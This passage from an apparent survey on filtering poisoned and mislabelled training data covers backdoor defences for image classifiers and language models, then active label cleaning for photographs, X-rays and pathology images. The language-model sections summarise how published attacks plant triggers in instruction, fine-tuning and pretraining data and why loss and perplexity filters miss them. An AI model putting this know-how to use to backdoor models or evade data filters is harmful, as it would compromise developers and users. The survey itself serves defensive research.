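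Wrong labels might also cause false alarms in Telltale. In the WaNet experiment, it flagged 104 clean samples, and the trained network's predictions differed from the given labels for 61 of them. Gao, Peng and colleagues regard such samples as noise. Some may have been mislabelled, although difficult images with correct labels would produce the same mismatch. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so the low false-alarm rate there may not hold on a carelessly labelled dataset.

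In *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) propose LABOR, which should catch both poisoned and mislabelled samples, although they tested it only on backdoors. LABOR groups the images without using labels, and people name each group after looking at a few members. It then removes each image whose group name differs from the prediction of a normally trained classifier. A dog with a trigger and the label "cat" should be grouped with the dogs while the classifier predicts "cat", so LABOR should remove it. It should also remove a dog that an annotator mislabelled, once the classifier has memorised the mistake.

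With three coloured patches in CIFAR-10, each aimed at a different class, LABOR reduced every attack's success rate from over 99% to at most 11.7%. It removed 6,537 samples, at most about 1,500 of them poisoned. Three similar patches are an easier test than seven different attacks. LABOR also can't detect clean-label poisoning.

Removing both poisoned and mislabelled samples is enough for someone who only wants a clean model. Someone who wants to correct the labels or find out whether there was an attack has to tell the two apart, and the loss trajectories of a mislabelled sample and a slowly learned dirty-label sample can look alike until the network learns the trigger. The losses of samples with the same trigger should then fall at about the same time, and in most attacks these samples all have the same label. The losses of ordinary mislabelled samples are more likely to fall one by one,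 unless the annotators made the same mistake repeatedly. Metadata Archaeology's mislabelled probes could help, because if the losses of a suspect group fall together much earlier than those of the probes, that is a reason to look for a trigger.

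## Poisoned fine-tuning data for language models

A classifier picks one label from a short list. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, so a sample's given label becomes a whole response. Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of samples, and usually averages the loss over the tokens of the response:

loss(x, y) = −(1/T) · [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))]

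Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of this average.

Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide a short piece of poison in a long response. Suppose an attacker appends a 10-token advertisement to an ordinary 50-token answer. If the average loss is 1.0 for the ordinary tokens and 6.0 for the advertisement, the loss of the whole sample is 1.83. Once the model has learned the advertisement, the loss on those 10 tokens is close to zero and the sample's loss drops to about 0.83. Clean answers can easily differ this much because of topic or wording, so neither value would necessarily stand out.

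Many fine-tuning runs also last only one to three epochs, so a loss trajectory has one to three points, compared with 30 in BaDLoss. Predictive entropy is harder to interpret too, because the model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens at each position, and much of the uncertainty concerns wording. A model can put nearly all its probability on responses that give the answer as Paris, but still split it between "Paris", "It" and "The" for the first word.

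### High loss in instruction data

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each written as an instruction with an example answer. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned the training data with the trigger phrase "James Bond" so that the model would classify any text containing the phrase as positive, even in tasks they had not poisoned.

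To choose the poisoned samples, they scored candidate texts by

φ(x) = Norm(number of times the trigger appears) − Norm(probability that x is positive)

where Norm rescales each quantity to lie between 0 and 1 and a separate language model supplies the probability. The highest scores go to strongly negative texts that repeat the trigger, and the attacker labels these as positive. With 100 such samples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative test texts containing the trigger. The test texts came from thirteen tasks the model had not trained on.

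These samples should have a high loss, because the attacker picked texts whose content contradicts the label. Wan and colleagues therefore trained the model for two epochs and removed the samples with the highest loss. Removing 6.3% of the training set eliminated half of the poisoned samples. In a training set of roughly 5,000 samples, that means deleting about 315 to remove 50 poisoned ones, a precision of around 16%.

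The result depends heavily on when the defender measures the loss:

| Training before measuring the loss | Share of data removed to eliminate half the poison (%) | Improvement over random removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 2.2 times |
| Two epochs | 6.3 | 7.9 times |
| Six epochs | 53.2 | None |

After six epochs, the filter was slightly worse than random removal, which would eliminate half the poison by deleting half the data. By then, the model had learned the poisoned samples too. Larger models needed fewer epochs to learn the backdoor, so the best time to measure probably comes earlier for them. A defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned has no direct way to find that time.

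After removing the 6.3% and retraining, Wan and colleagues compared the result with two simpler defences:

| Defence | Triggered texts misclassified (%) | Validation accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, ten epochs of training | 92.8 | – |
| Remove high-loss samples and retrain | 35.2 | 3.0 |
| Stop training after two epochs | 21.4 | 4.5 |
| Use a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9 | 8.0 |

Stopping early weakened the attack more than filtering did, but reduced accuracy by a further 1.5%. It worked because the model learned the ordinary tasks much faster than the backdoor. ABL is based on the opposite assumption and looks for poison among the samples learned first.

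Wan and colleagues tested the filter only on samples with false labels. The clean-label version of their attack uses positive texts that a model would classify as negative. With 100 of these in the training data, the model misclassified 55.6% of triggered texts. Such samples should also start with a high loss, but so should any other positive review with unusual wording.

### Poison with a lower loss than clean data

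A recent test of the same filter gave the reverse result. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies attackers who publish backdoored fine-tuning data that also raises a model's score on a popular benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use the data. The researchers poisoned between 2% and 10% of the data for three tasks and ranked the samples by loss after two epochs, as Wan and colleagues had.

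The AUC of the high-loss filter was 0.029 for multiple-choice questions, 0.000 for tweet sentiment and 0.000 for requests that a model might wrongly refuse, because nearly every poisoned sample had a lower loss than the clean samples. A filter that removed low-loss samples instead would have scored 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000, and the paper acknowledges that reversing the filter might help.

Two epochs were early enough to catch some of the poison in one experiment but too late in the other. The models, tasks, triggers and number of poisoned samples all differed, so it isn't clear which of these reversed the order. The poisoning rate alone is unlikely to explain it, because it was about 2% both in Wan and colleagues' experiment and in the refusal task. Each setting in the newer paper also had only one run. As with images, a defender still has to decide which end of the ranking to delete without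 knowing the attack.

Perplexity filters avoid the question of timing by scoring text with a separate model that has not trained on the suspect data. They usually remove text with high perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text reads badly. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the older language model GPT-2 scored the prompts, and poisoned prompts had a lower median perplexity than clean ones in all three tasks. For tweets, the median was 59 for poisoned prompts and 233 for clean ones. With false alarms limited to 5%, the filter found 2.8% of the poisoned prompts in the multiple-choice task and none in the other two.

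Other recent attacks have produced similar results. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased responses planted in instruction data had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for benign responses. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons written reasoning steps, a perplexity threshold that flagged 15% of the poisoned samples also flagged 18% of the clean ones, worse than picking at random. Attackers can now write poison with a language model, and such text is probably more predictable than human writing.

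Other ways of examining the text don't necessarily help. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of anomalous text and a language model that judged the quality of each sample. Most configurations found no poisoned samples, and the best had an F1 of 0.378. The poisoned samples were ordinary, relevant question-and-answer pairs with no harmful content.

### From a few seeds to their neighbours

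He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, use the loss only to find a few samples that are very likely poisoned, then search for others that resemble them. They applied the method to text classification, where each sample still has a single label. Like dataset cartography, it records the probability p of the given label after every epoch, but it averages a different quantity:

inverse confidence = average over epochs of 1 / (1 − p)

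For small losses, 1 − p is almost equal to the loss, so this is roughly the average of 1/loss. It gives great weight to any epoch in which the model is nearly certain. An invented example with three epochs shows the effect:

| Sample | p after epochs 1, 2, 3 | Average p | Inverse confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean text | 0.95, 0.99, 0.995 | 0.978 | 107 |
| Trigger learned after the first epoch | 0.60, 0.999, 0.9999 | 0.866 | 3,668 |

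The clean text looks more suspicious when ranked by average probability, but the triggered text looks far more suspicious when ranked by inverse confidence. The method can therefore detect a trigger that the model learns a little late, as long as the model ends up extremely confident about it.

SEEP takes the 1% of samples with the highest inverse confidence as seeds, which are its first suspects. It then adds the five nearest neighbours of each seed, comparing samples by their representations in the model's last hidden layer, and repeats this for each new suspect. It also estimates the density of seeds across the space of these representations, and stops when the average density around the newest suspects is close to zero.

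He and colleagues tested SEEP on four datasets, with 20% of the training data poisoned. They used four attacks, which inserted rare words, inserted a sentence, changed the grammatical structure, or replaced words with synonyms. They fine-tuned BERT for three epochs and compared several defences, including ABL. The table gives attack success rates (%), averaged over the four attacks. The last column gives the rate for a model trained without poisoned data.

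| Dataset | No defence | ABL | SEEP | Model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 98.4 | 47.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 98.5 | 98.9 | 50.4 | 43.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 99.7 | 49.8 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 99.6 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 6.6 |

With SEEP, the attack success rate on OLID was 50.4%, only 7 points above the clean model's rate. ABL's averages are misleading because it stopped attacks either almost completely or hardly at all. The success rate with ABL was at most 1% in seven of the sixteen dataset-attack combinations and above 92% in the other nine. For example, ABL stopped the rare-word attack on SST-2 but not on AG News.

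The seeds have to be nearly free of clean samples, because the search for neighbours spreads any mistake. When He and colleagues chose the seeds by average probability, SEEP wrongly flagged 46% of the clean samples on SST-2 under the synonym attack and missed 37% of the poisoned ones. With inverse confidence, it wrongly flagged 6% and missed 10%. The search was just as important. When they removed the same number of samples using inverse confidence alone, the synonym attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time on SST-2, compared with 29.4% for the full method. PIPD, the defence for images, also used the loss only as a starting point.

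SEEP also worked when only 1% of the data was poisoned. On SST-2, the synonym attack succeeded 26.3% of the time after SEEP, close to the clean model's 22.4%, compared with 82.0% after ABL. Lower poisoning rates are a problem for SEEP because it always takes 1% of the data as seeds. If 0.1% is poisoned, at least nine out of ten seeds are clean, and the search starts mostly from ordinary text. A smaller set of seeds could avoid this, but the defender would need some idea of the poisoning rate to choose its size.

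### The spectral entropy of a gradient

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the shape of the loss gradient, rather than the loss itself, to detect poisoned samples. The method works for models that generate text, and it takes a single pass through the data before fine-tuning starts, so the number of epochs doesn't matter.

For each sample, GradSentry computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output layer, which turns the internal representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The gradient is a large matrix that describes how the sample would change this layer. Any matrix can be broken down into a sum of simple patterns of change, each with a singular value that measures its strength. GradSentry keeps the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, from a part of the matrix, and computes

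q_j = σ_j / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₆)

spectral entropy = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + q₁₆ log q₁₆) / log 16

The result is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. For example, with four singular values and log 4 in the denominator, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12, while shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. Despite its name, spectral entropy doesn't measure how uncertain the model is about its answer.

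Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to have higher scores, because the model learns from them both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output. GradSentry plots the distribution of the scores, which should have one peak for clean samples and one for poisoned samples, and sets the threshold at the lowest point between them. If it finds no clear low point, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

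The experiments used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets. In each dataset, 10% of the samples had a trigger in the prompt and a phrase at the end of the answer telling the user to click on a malicious link. The table compares GradSentry with two filters that group similar samples, CUBE by their internal representations and GraCeFul by their gradients.

| Filter | Recall (%) | F1 on WebQA (%) | F1 on the other three datasets (%) |
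|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98.2–100 | 49.5–52.6 | 31.3–71.0 |
| GraCeFul | 88.5–100 | 93.9–94.6 | 99.2–100 |
| GradSentry | 100 | 69.7–73.4 | 97.4–99.9 |

GradSentry found every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, but on WebQA little more than half of the samples it flagged were poisoned (an F1 of about 70%). GraCeFul had a higher F1 in 15 of the 16 combinations. On WebQA, it missed between 35 and 39 of the 340 poisoned samples, but the attack success rate after fine-tuning was still zero.

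GradSentry's advantage is clearer at other poisoning rates. Its recall was 100% at rates from 1% to 90%, while the F1 of both GraCeFul and CUBE fell to 50% or less once most of the data was poisoned. On clean data, GradSentry kept 97% of the samples on average, compared with 79% for GraCeFul and 73% for CUBE.

None of the baselines ranks samples by training loss, so the results don't show whether spectral entropy is better than a loss filter. The closest comparison is with ONION, which cleans individual inputs by removing words that raise their perplexity, but doesn't filter the training set. With ONION, the attack that rewrites prompts in the style of the Bible still succeeded more than 92% of the time on every dataset. A loss filter might do well here, since the attacker's phrase is the same in every poisoned answer.

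The formula also suggests a simpler explanation for part of GradSentry's success. The gradient is a sum with one term per token,

G = Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

where p_t is the list of predicted probabilities at position t, e_t has a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere, and h_t is the internal representation. Each term adds at most one singular value above zero. If only the response counts towards the loss, as is common in fine-tuning, a response of T tokens has at most T such values, and for T up to 16 its spectral entropy cannot exceed log T / log 16. A two-token answer can reach at most 0.25, and a score above 0.7 requires at least seven tokens.

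Clean answers to factual questions are often just a name or a date, while every poisoned answer also contains the phrase about the link. GradSentry may therefore be partly detecting long answers. If so, it would give a low score to Wan and colleagues' poison, whose responses are only a word or two, such as "positive". Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method and adds ordinary sentences to the prompt and part of the correct answer to the response. Recall stayed at 100%, but those poisoned responses still ended with the same phrase. A test with long clean answers and short poisoned ones would be more informative.

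*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (2025) uses gradients to estimate how much a training sample affects a given prediction, which is called its influence. The method computes this before and after reversing the sentiment of the text, and flags samples whose influence is strong and doesn't change. Reversing the sentiment should change the influence of an ordinary review, but a trigger works regardless of sentiment. Removing the flagged 1% of the data restored performance almost to that of a clean model on sentiment and mathematics tasks.

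### A near-constant number of poisoned samples

Most of these experiments poison at least 1% of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) show why a percentage can be the wrong measure for large datasets. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. The attack made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

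The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results. The number of poisoned samples needed varies by attack, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a safe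 assistant.

If the number of poisoned samples stays fixed while the dataset grows, a filter's precision falls even if the filter itself gets no worse. Take a filter that catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. With 250 poisoned documents in the dataset, it flags about 238 of them, plus a number of clean documents that grows with the dataset:

| Documents in the dataset | Clean documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
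|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 998 | 19% |
| 1 million | 9,998 | 2.3% |
| 10 million | 99,998 | 0.24% |

In the last row, a reviewer would have to read about 420 flagged documents to find one poisoned document. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 42,000. GradSentry's best result on unpoisoned data was 3 false alarms in 5,000 samples, or 0.06%. At that rate, it would flag about 6,000 clean documents in 10 million, and even with perfect recall, only 4% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. A test on 5,000 samples is also too small to establish a rate of one in 42,000.

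Low precision matters less if nobody has to read the flagged documents. Deleting them all would remove 1% of the dataset and leave 12 or 13 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the flagged clean documents wouldn't be a random sample, so deleting them might remove much of the text in a rare language, for instance, and that loss could be hard to notice. An attacker could also plant more documents. At 95% recall, 250 out of 5,000 poisoned documents would remain, so the attacker would need to plant twenty times as many but could still succeed.

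### Pretraining and preference data

No published work appears to test a loss or perplexity filter on the pretraining data of a frontier-scale model. Pretraining often passes over most documents only once, so those documents have no loss trajectory. A defender could compute all the losses afterwards with the finished model, but that takes another pass through the data, and the model may have learned the backdoor by then.

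The nearest thing to such a test is a small check in *Winter Soldier* (2025), which plants hidden behaviour in a language model during pretraining. Under Llama 3.2 8B, the poisoned texts had an average perplexity of 8.6, and a separate quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. *Winter Soldier* concludes that either filter could remove them. However, the perplexity is hard to interpret without values for clean text, and the poisoned texts were not designed to look natural. Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents should also be easy to find by perplexity, since they contain hundreds of random tokens. Their other pretraining attack, which makes a model switch from English to German, should be harder to find this way because fluent German is ordinary text.

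Pretraining data also goes through other filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tracks text planted on web pages through crawling, extraction and filtering to measure how much of it ends up in a training set. These filters mostly screen for spam and poor writing, so a poisoned page could pass them because it is fluent, which is also why it passes a perplexity filter.

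Preference data consists of pairs of responses, one marked as better, and developers use it to adjust a model after instruction tuning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also poisoned preference data and trained models on it with direct preference optimisation. The attack succeeded on at most 30% of triggered inputs, although the models had learned to prefer the poisoned responses. The paper tested its filters only on ordinary fine-tuning data. A loss filter for preference data would have to work differently, because the loss depends on how much more probable the model makes one response than the other. A pair can have a low loss even if the model assigns both responses a low probability.

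## Choosing which labels people should recheck: active label cleaning

Experts have time to check only a few of the labels a filter might flag. For example, the US National Institutes of Health published 112,000 chest X-rays with labels that an error-prone program extracted from radiologists' reports. Experts later reviewed about 4,500 of the images in one project and 30,000 randomly chosen images in another.

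*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) studies how to better choose which images annotators should relabel. Every image already has at least one label, some labels are wrong, and annotators can supply a fixed number of new ones. The goal is to finish with as many correct labels as possible, which helps with testing models as well as training them. Ordinary active learning instead starts with unlabelled samples and aims to make the model accurate.

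### Loss minus entropy

Bernhardt and colleagues rank the images by

score = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + … + q_K log p_K) − H(x)

where p₁ to p_K are the model's class probabilities, H(x) is their entropy, and q₁ to q_K are the shares of the labels collected so far that name each class. If the image has only one label, the first part is simply its training loss, so the score is loss minus entropy.

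A high loss suggests that the label is wrong. Subtracting the entropy moves ambiguous images down the list, because annotators disagree about them and it takes more labels to settle each one. The three invented samples from the opening section get these scores, computed from unrounded values:

| Sample | Training loss | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 3.91 | 0.38 | 3.54 |
| Triggered | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
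| Ordinary | 0.36 | 0.80 | −0.45 |

With a budget for one image, the annotators would check the mislabelled one, not the ordinary one that entropy alone would have chosen.

The score can be positive only when the model assigns the highest probability to a class other than the given one, because entropy is a weighted average of the losses under every possible label and so is never smaller than the loss for the most probable class. Once a network has learned a trigger, it predicts the attacker's label, so the poisoned image scores just below zero, like thousands of easy clean images. Reviewers would reach it only if the budget let them check every image with a positive score first.

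Before the network has learned the trigger, dirty-label poison can get a high score. The dog labelled "cat" in the discussion of EL2N had a probability of 0.01 for "cat" and an entropy of 0.31, which gives a score of 4.30, higher than the mislabelled sample above. Active label cleaning could therefore send dirty-label poison to a reviewer, who might or might not recognise it as an attack. Bernhardt and colleagues didn't test this. Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning*, reviewed 101 papers on data cleaning but deliberately excluded work on poisoning.

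### Asking until one label leads

The cleaning procedure repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining images with a model trained on the current labels.
2. Show the top image to a new annotator and record the label.
3. Ask further annotators about the same image until one class has more votes than any other. The original label counts as one vote.
4. Take the image off the list and go on to the next, until the budget runs out.

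A correct label on a clear image needs only one review, because the first annotator confirms it, but a wrong label needs at least two, because the first correct answer only ties with the existing label.

On ambiguous images, this rule can settle on the wrong class. Suppose there are two plausible classes and each annotator picks the right one two times in three. A wrong label gets corrected only if the next two annotators are both right (44% of the time), while a correct label gets overturned if both are wrong (11%). Reviewing such images therefore improves the dataset only if more than a fifth of them start out mislabelled. Bernhardt and colleagues write that their approach doesn't flip correct labels, but that is true only if annotators supply enough labels for each image, and the rule often stops after one or two.

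### Photographs and chest X-rays

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the reviews with images that many people had already labelled. CIFAR10H contains the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with about 51 human labels each. Each simulated review draws one label at random from the distribution of human labels for that image, so it labels a blurred cat "dog" about as often as people did. The wrong starting labels come from a flattened version of the same distribution.

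The second dataset, NoisyCXR, has 26,684 chest X-rays from the NIH collection, labelled for whether they show signs of pneumonia. Radiologists reviewed all of them, and Bernhardt and colleagues treat their labels as correct. The starting labels come partly from the NIH program, but two of its categories, consolidation and infiltration, are ambiguous about signs of pneumonia. Nearly half of the images were in these categories and had no pneumonia label. For those images, Bernhardt and colleagues used the radiologists' labels and flipped 10% of them at random. These flips make up about 1,250 of the 3,350 wrong labels, so more than a third of the errors are artificial and probably easier to find than real ones.

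When an ordinary network trained on the mislabelled dataset ranked its labels for review, reaching 90% correct labels took 2.5 times fewer reviews than random selection on CIFAR10H and 3 times fewer on NoisyCXR. Bernhardt and colleagues report up to 4 times fewer reviews overall.

However, the starting labels were 85% correct on CIFAR10H and 87% correct on NoisyCXR, so reaching 90% meant correcting about a third of the errors in the photographs and a fifth of those in the X-rays, presumably the easiest ones to find. The next table gives the percentage of correct labels after a larger budget of 4,500 new labels for CIFAR10H, this time with 30% wrong at the start, and 4,000 for NoisyCXR.

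| Ranking by | CIFAR10H | NoisyCXR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Self-supervised network | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Ideal ranking that knows the true labels | 99.4 | 100 |

The ordinary network's ranking led to the correction of about 70% of the errors in CIFAR10H but only 55% of those in NoisyCXR.

### How much the entropy term adds

Most of the improvement in these results comes from the loss. In one CIFAR10H test, subtracting the entropy raised the final share of correct labels only from 91.0% to 91.9%. It did move errors on clear images ahead of errors on difficult ones in the review order. But when 30% of the labels were wrong, more than three-quarters of the errors were on images that people found clear, so there was little to gain from postponing the rest.

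On NoisyCXR, the entropy mattered even less, and Bernhardt and colleagues left it out of the main simulation. They suspect that this has to do with there being only two classes, and the formula supports them. If p is the probability of the given label, the score with two classes becomes

score = (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / p)

This score falls steadily as p rises from 0 to about 0.78, so labels to which the model gives a probability below 0.5 are in the same order as if they were ranked by loss alone. Subtracting the entropy can change the order only among labels with a probability above 0.5, which people with a limited budget may never get to recheck.

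Bernhardt and colleagues also tried BALD, an active learning score that is high for images on which different versions of a model disagree. Networks trained on the cleaned labels were almost equally accurate with either score (68.3% with BALD and 68.4% with loss minus entropy, up from 64.1%), but BALD led to far fewer corrections. It gives high scores to images near the boundary between two classes, which are useful for training but often have correct labels. The choice of score therefore depends on whether the user wants a better model or a better dataset.

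A model can also be improved without cleaning its labels. When the self-supervised network chose the images to recheck, cleaning raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 64.1% to 70.9%. A network that first learned from the images without labels reached 78.7% when trained on the noisy labels, and cleaning added only 1.6 points.

### Wrong labels in the test set

The case for human review is stronger for test data than for training data, since no training method can compensate for wrong test labels. Bernhardt and colleagues compared two networks on 50,000 test images, 40% of which had wrong labels, with errors that depended on the content of the image. The networks were 69.9% and 65.8% accurate against the true labels, but 45.9% and 46.5% against the noisy ones, so a developer using the noisy labels would have chosen the worse network.

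Rechecking the top 10% of the ranking reduced the share of wrong labels from 40% to 31.3%. Nearly 87% of the selected images had been mislabelled, compared with the 40% expected from random selection. The better network now scored 49.97% and the worse one 49.90%. After rechecking 20%, the gap was still only 0.6 points, compared with a true gap of more than 4 points. Partly cleaning a very noisy test set may therefore stop a comparison from being misleading but still leave it inconclusive.

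### When the ranking model learned from the wrong labels

The model that ranks the labels has usually trained on them, including the wrong ones. Bernhardt and colleagues measured how often three kinds of network reproduced their training labels, using CIFAR10H with 15% wrong:

| Network | Wrong labels reproduced (%) | Correct labels reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.5 | 92.4 |
| Co-teaching | 26.8 | 88.4 |
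| Self-supervised | 12.6 | 85.4 |

The ordinary network reproduced nearly half of the wrong labels, and these errors were hard to find because a label that the network reproduces can't have a positive score. The self-supervised network learned its features from the images alone and used the labels only to train a single final layer, which is too simple to memorise many exceptions. Its predictions differed from about 1,310 of the 1,500 wrong labels, compared with 820 for the ordinary network. But they also differed from about 1,240 of the 8,500 correct labels, nearly twice as many as for the ordinary network.

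The backdoor defence DBD also relies on self-supervised training to keep the loss of poisoned images high. The self-supervised ranking could therefore also be the best of the three at flagging dirty-label poison for review, though no experiment here tests this.

Updating the network with new labels as they arrive can improve the ranking. When Bernhardt and colleagues updated the ordinary network after every 500 new labels, the final share of correct labels on CIFAR10H rose from 91.3% to 93.2%. With the self-supervised network, the share rose by only 0.3 points because that network had fewer mistakes to correct.

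Such updates may not be enough when the errors are systematic. The ranking still worked with half of all labels wrong, as long as the errors were spread evenly over the other classes. It got worse when the errors followed a pattern and the most common label for some classes, such as dog, cat and deer, was no longer the correct one. A model trained on such data learns the wrong labels for these classes and flags the correct ones as errors. Bernhardt and colleagues say random selection can work better once most labels are wrong.

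### Pathologists and crowdsourced boxes

In *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by training their cleaning models only on labels that pathologists have checked. The deposits are clumps of immune proteins that help doctors diagnose kidney disease, and they appear in electron-microscope images as dark patches with blurred edges. Five medical students drew boxes around the deposits, but they missed some, boxed some background, misplaced some boxes and sometimes put several deposits in one box.

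Three senior pathologists corrected part of this work, starting with 40 of the 747 training images, chosen at random. Tan and colleagues then trained one detector on all the pathologists' boxes and a second on only those that the students had also drawn. Both detectors searched the remaining images. Boxes that only the second detector found, or that only the students had drawn, counted as doubtful. The pathologists next checked the 40 images with the highest total score for doubtful boxes. After four such rounds, they had checked 200 images.

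In the other 547 images, the first detector replaced the students' boxes where the two roughly agreed and added deposits that only it had found. The doubtful boxes went to the pathologists, after an automatic check had removed students' boxes that enclosed a smaller detected deposit. This check cut the pathologists' correction time by about 10%.

The table gives the average precision on test images, counting a predicted box as correct if its overlap with a true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The cost is a percentage of the cost of having pathologists label everything.

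| Training labels | Average precision (%) | Cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Students only | 48.4 | 3.5 |
| General active label cleaning | 63.7 | 26.7 |
| Tan and colleagues, images chosen at random | 64.1 | 31.7 |
| Tan and colleagues, complete method | 67.2 | 26.7 |
| Pathologists only | 70.1 | 100 |

The complete method gained 18.8 percentage points over the students' labels and came within 3 points of full expert labelling at about a quarter of the cost. Most of the gain came from having pathologists check images, since checking randomly chosen ones gained 15.7 points. The ranking added another 3.1 and reduced the cost by 5 points.

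The 547 partly corrected images seem to have added little. A detector trained only on the 200 fully checked images scored 65.5%, less than 2 points below the final result. For this task, a small set of reliable labels was far more useful than a large set of poor ones. A team in a similar position could reasonably start by discarding the crowd's boxes and spending the whole budget on having experts fully label fewer images.

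The cost figures depend on an assumed ratio of 1 to 10 between the cost of students' and pathologists' work. The 200 checked images alone are 26.8% of the training set, a slightly higher percentage than the method's total cost, so correcting existing boxes must count as cheaper than drawing new ones. A hospital with different wages or slower reviewers would save a different amount.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a public set of blood cell images with simulated annotation errors. Average precision rose from 83.8% to 88.6%, compared with 90.5% for clean labels. The general cleaning method did slightly better than random selection here, but worse in the main experiment. With only 205 training images, such small differences may be due to chance.

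### Checking an old label or buying a new one

A team that also has unlabelled data could spend the next payment on a second opinion about an old sample or a first label for a new one. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, put both options on one scale. For a sample with labels from one or more annotators, their score is a weighted average of three kinds of estimate:

- the model's probability for the consensus label, which is the current best guess at the true class
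- for each annotator, the probability of the consensus label given that annotator's answer
- 1/K, the probability of a random guess among K classes

For an unlabelled sample, the score averages only the model's highest probability and 1/K. The samples with the lowest scores get the next labels.

The following invented example has ten classes and weights every estimate equally. An annotator's answer is converted to a probability of 0.91 for the named class and 0.01 for each other class. In every row, the model assigns 0.90 to "dog" and 0.02 to "cat".

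| Labels so far | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One "cat" | (0.02 + 0.91 + 0.10) / 3 | 0.34 |
| None | (0.90 + 0.10) / 2 | 0.50 |
| One "dog" | (0.90 + 0.91 + 0.10) / 3 | 0.64 |
| Two "dog" | (0.90 + 0.91 + 0.91 + 0.10) / 4 | 0.71 |

The sample labelled "cat" comes first because its only label differs from the model's prediction. The unlabelled sample comes next, ahead of those whose labels match the model's prediction. The random-guess term has less influence as a sample gets more labels, so the method doesn't keep sending people a sample that many have already disagreed about.

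In practice, the weights differ. An annotator who often agrees with others on the same samples gets a higher weight, and the model's weight depends on how often it predicts the consensus. The model scores each labelled sample without having trained on it, as in confident learning. Goh and Mueller also rescale the model's probabilities to make them less overconfident, because its predictions determine which labels it trains on next.

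Goh and Mueller compared labelling only new samples with choosing freely between labelling new samples and relabelling old ones. The data were a robot's sensor readings, each labelled with one of four directions, and simulated annotators gave random wrong answers at different rates. The free choice was at least as accurate at every error rate, and Goh and Mueller call relabelling vital when annotators are wrong more than 20% of the time. However, the two approaches also used different scores, entropy for new samples only and ActiveLab for the free choice, so part of the advantage could come from the better score. There were also only 1,500 unlabelled samples to choose from, and with millions, labelling a new sample would more often be worth the money.

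Goh and Mueller also report that ActiveLab cleans an already labelled dataset better than Bernhardt and colleagues' score, but the printed formulas give some reason to doubt this. The paper gives that score with its original sign, so high values mean suspicious labels, but the paper's general rule is to relabel the samples with the lowest scores. Applied literally, this rule would select the least suspicious labels first. This may be only an error in the text, which the published code could confirm or rule out.

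### Cleaning the records that change the model most

*ActiveClean* (Krishnan, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a method meant to produce a good model after cleaning only part of a dataset. It deals with errors in tables of records, which can affect the label or any other entry. For example, the same company may appear as both "Pfizer" and "Pfizer Inc."

Cleaning a few records and retraining on the mixture can make a model worse. Krishnan and colleagues give an example with a straight line fitted to points, some of which an error has shifted sideways. Correcting only two of them tilts the line in the opposite direction to the true one. ActiveClean instead starts from the model trained on the dirty data and improves it in small steps:

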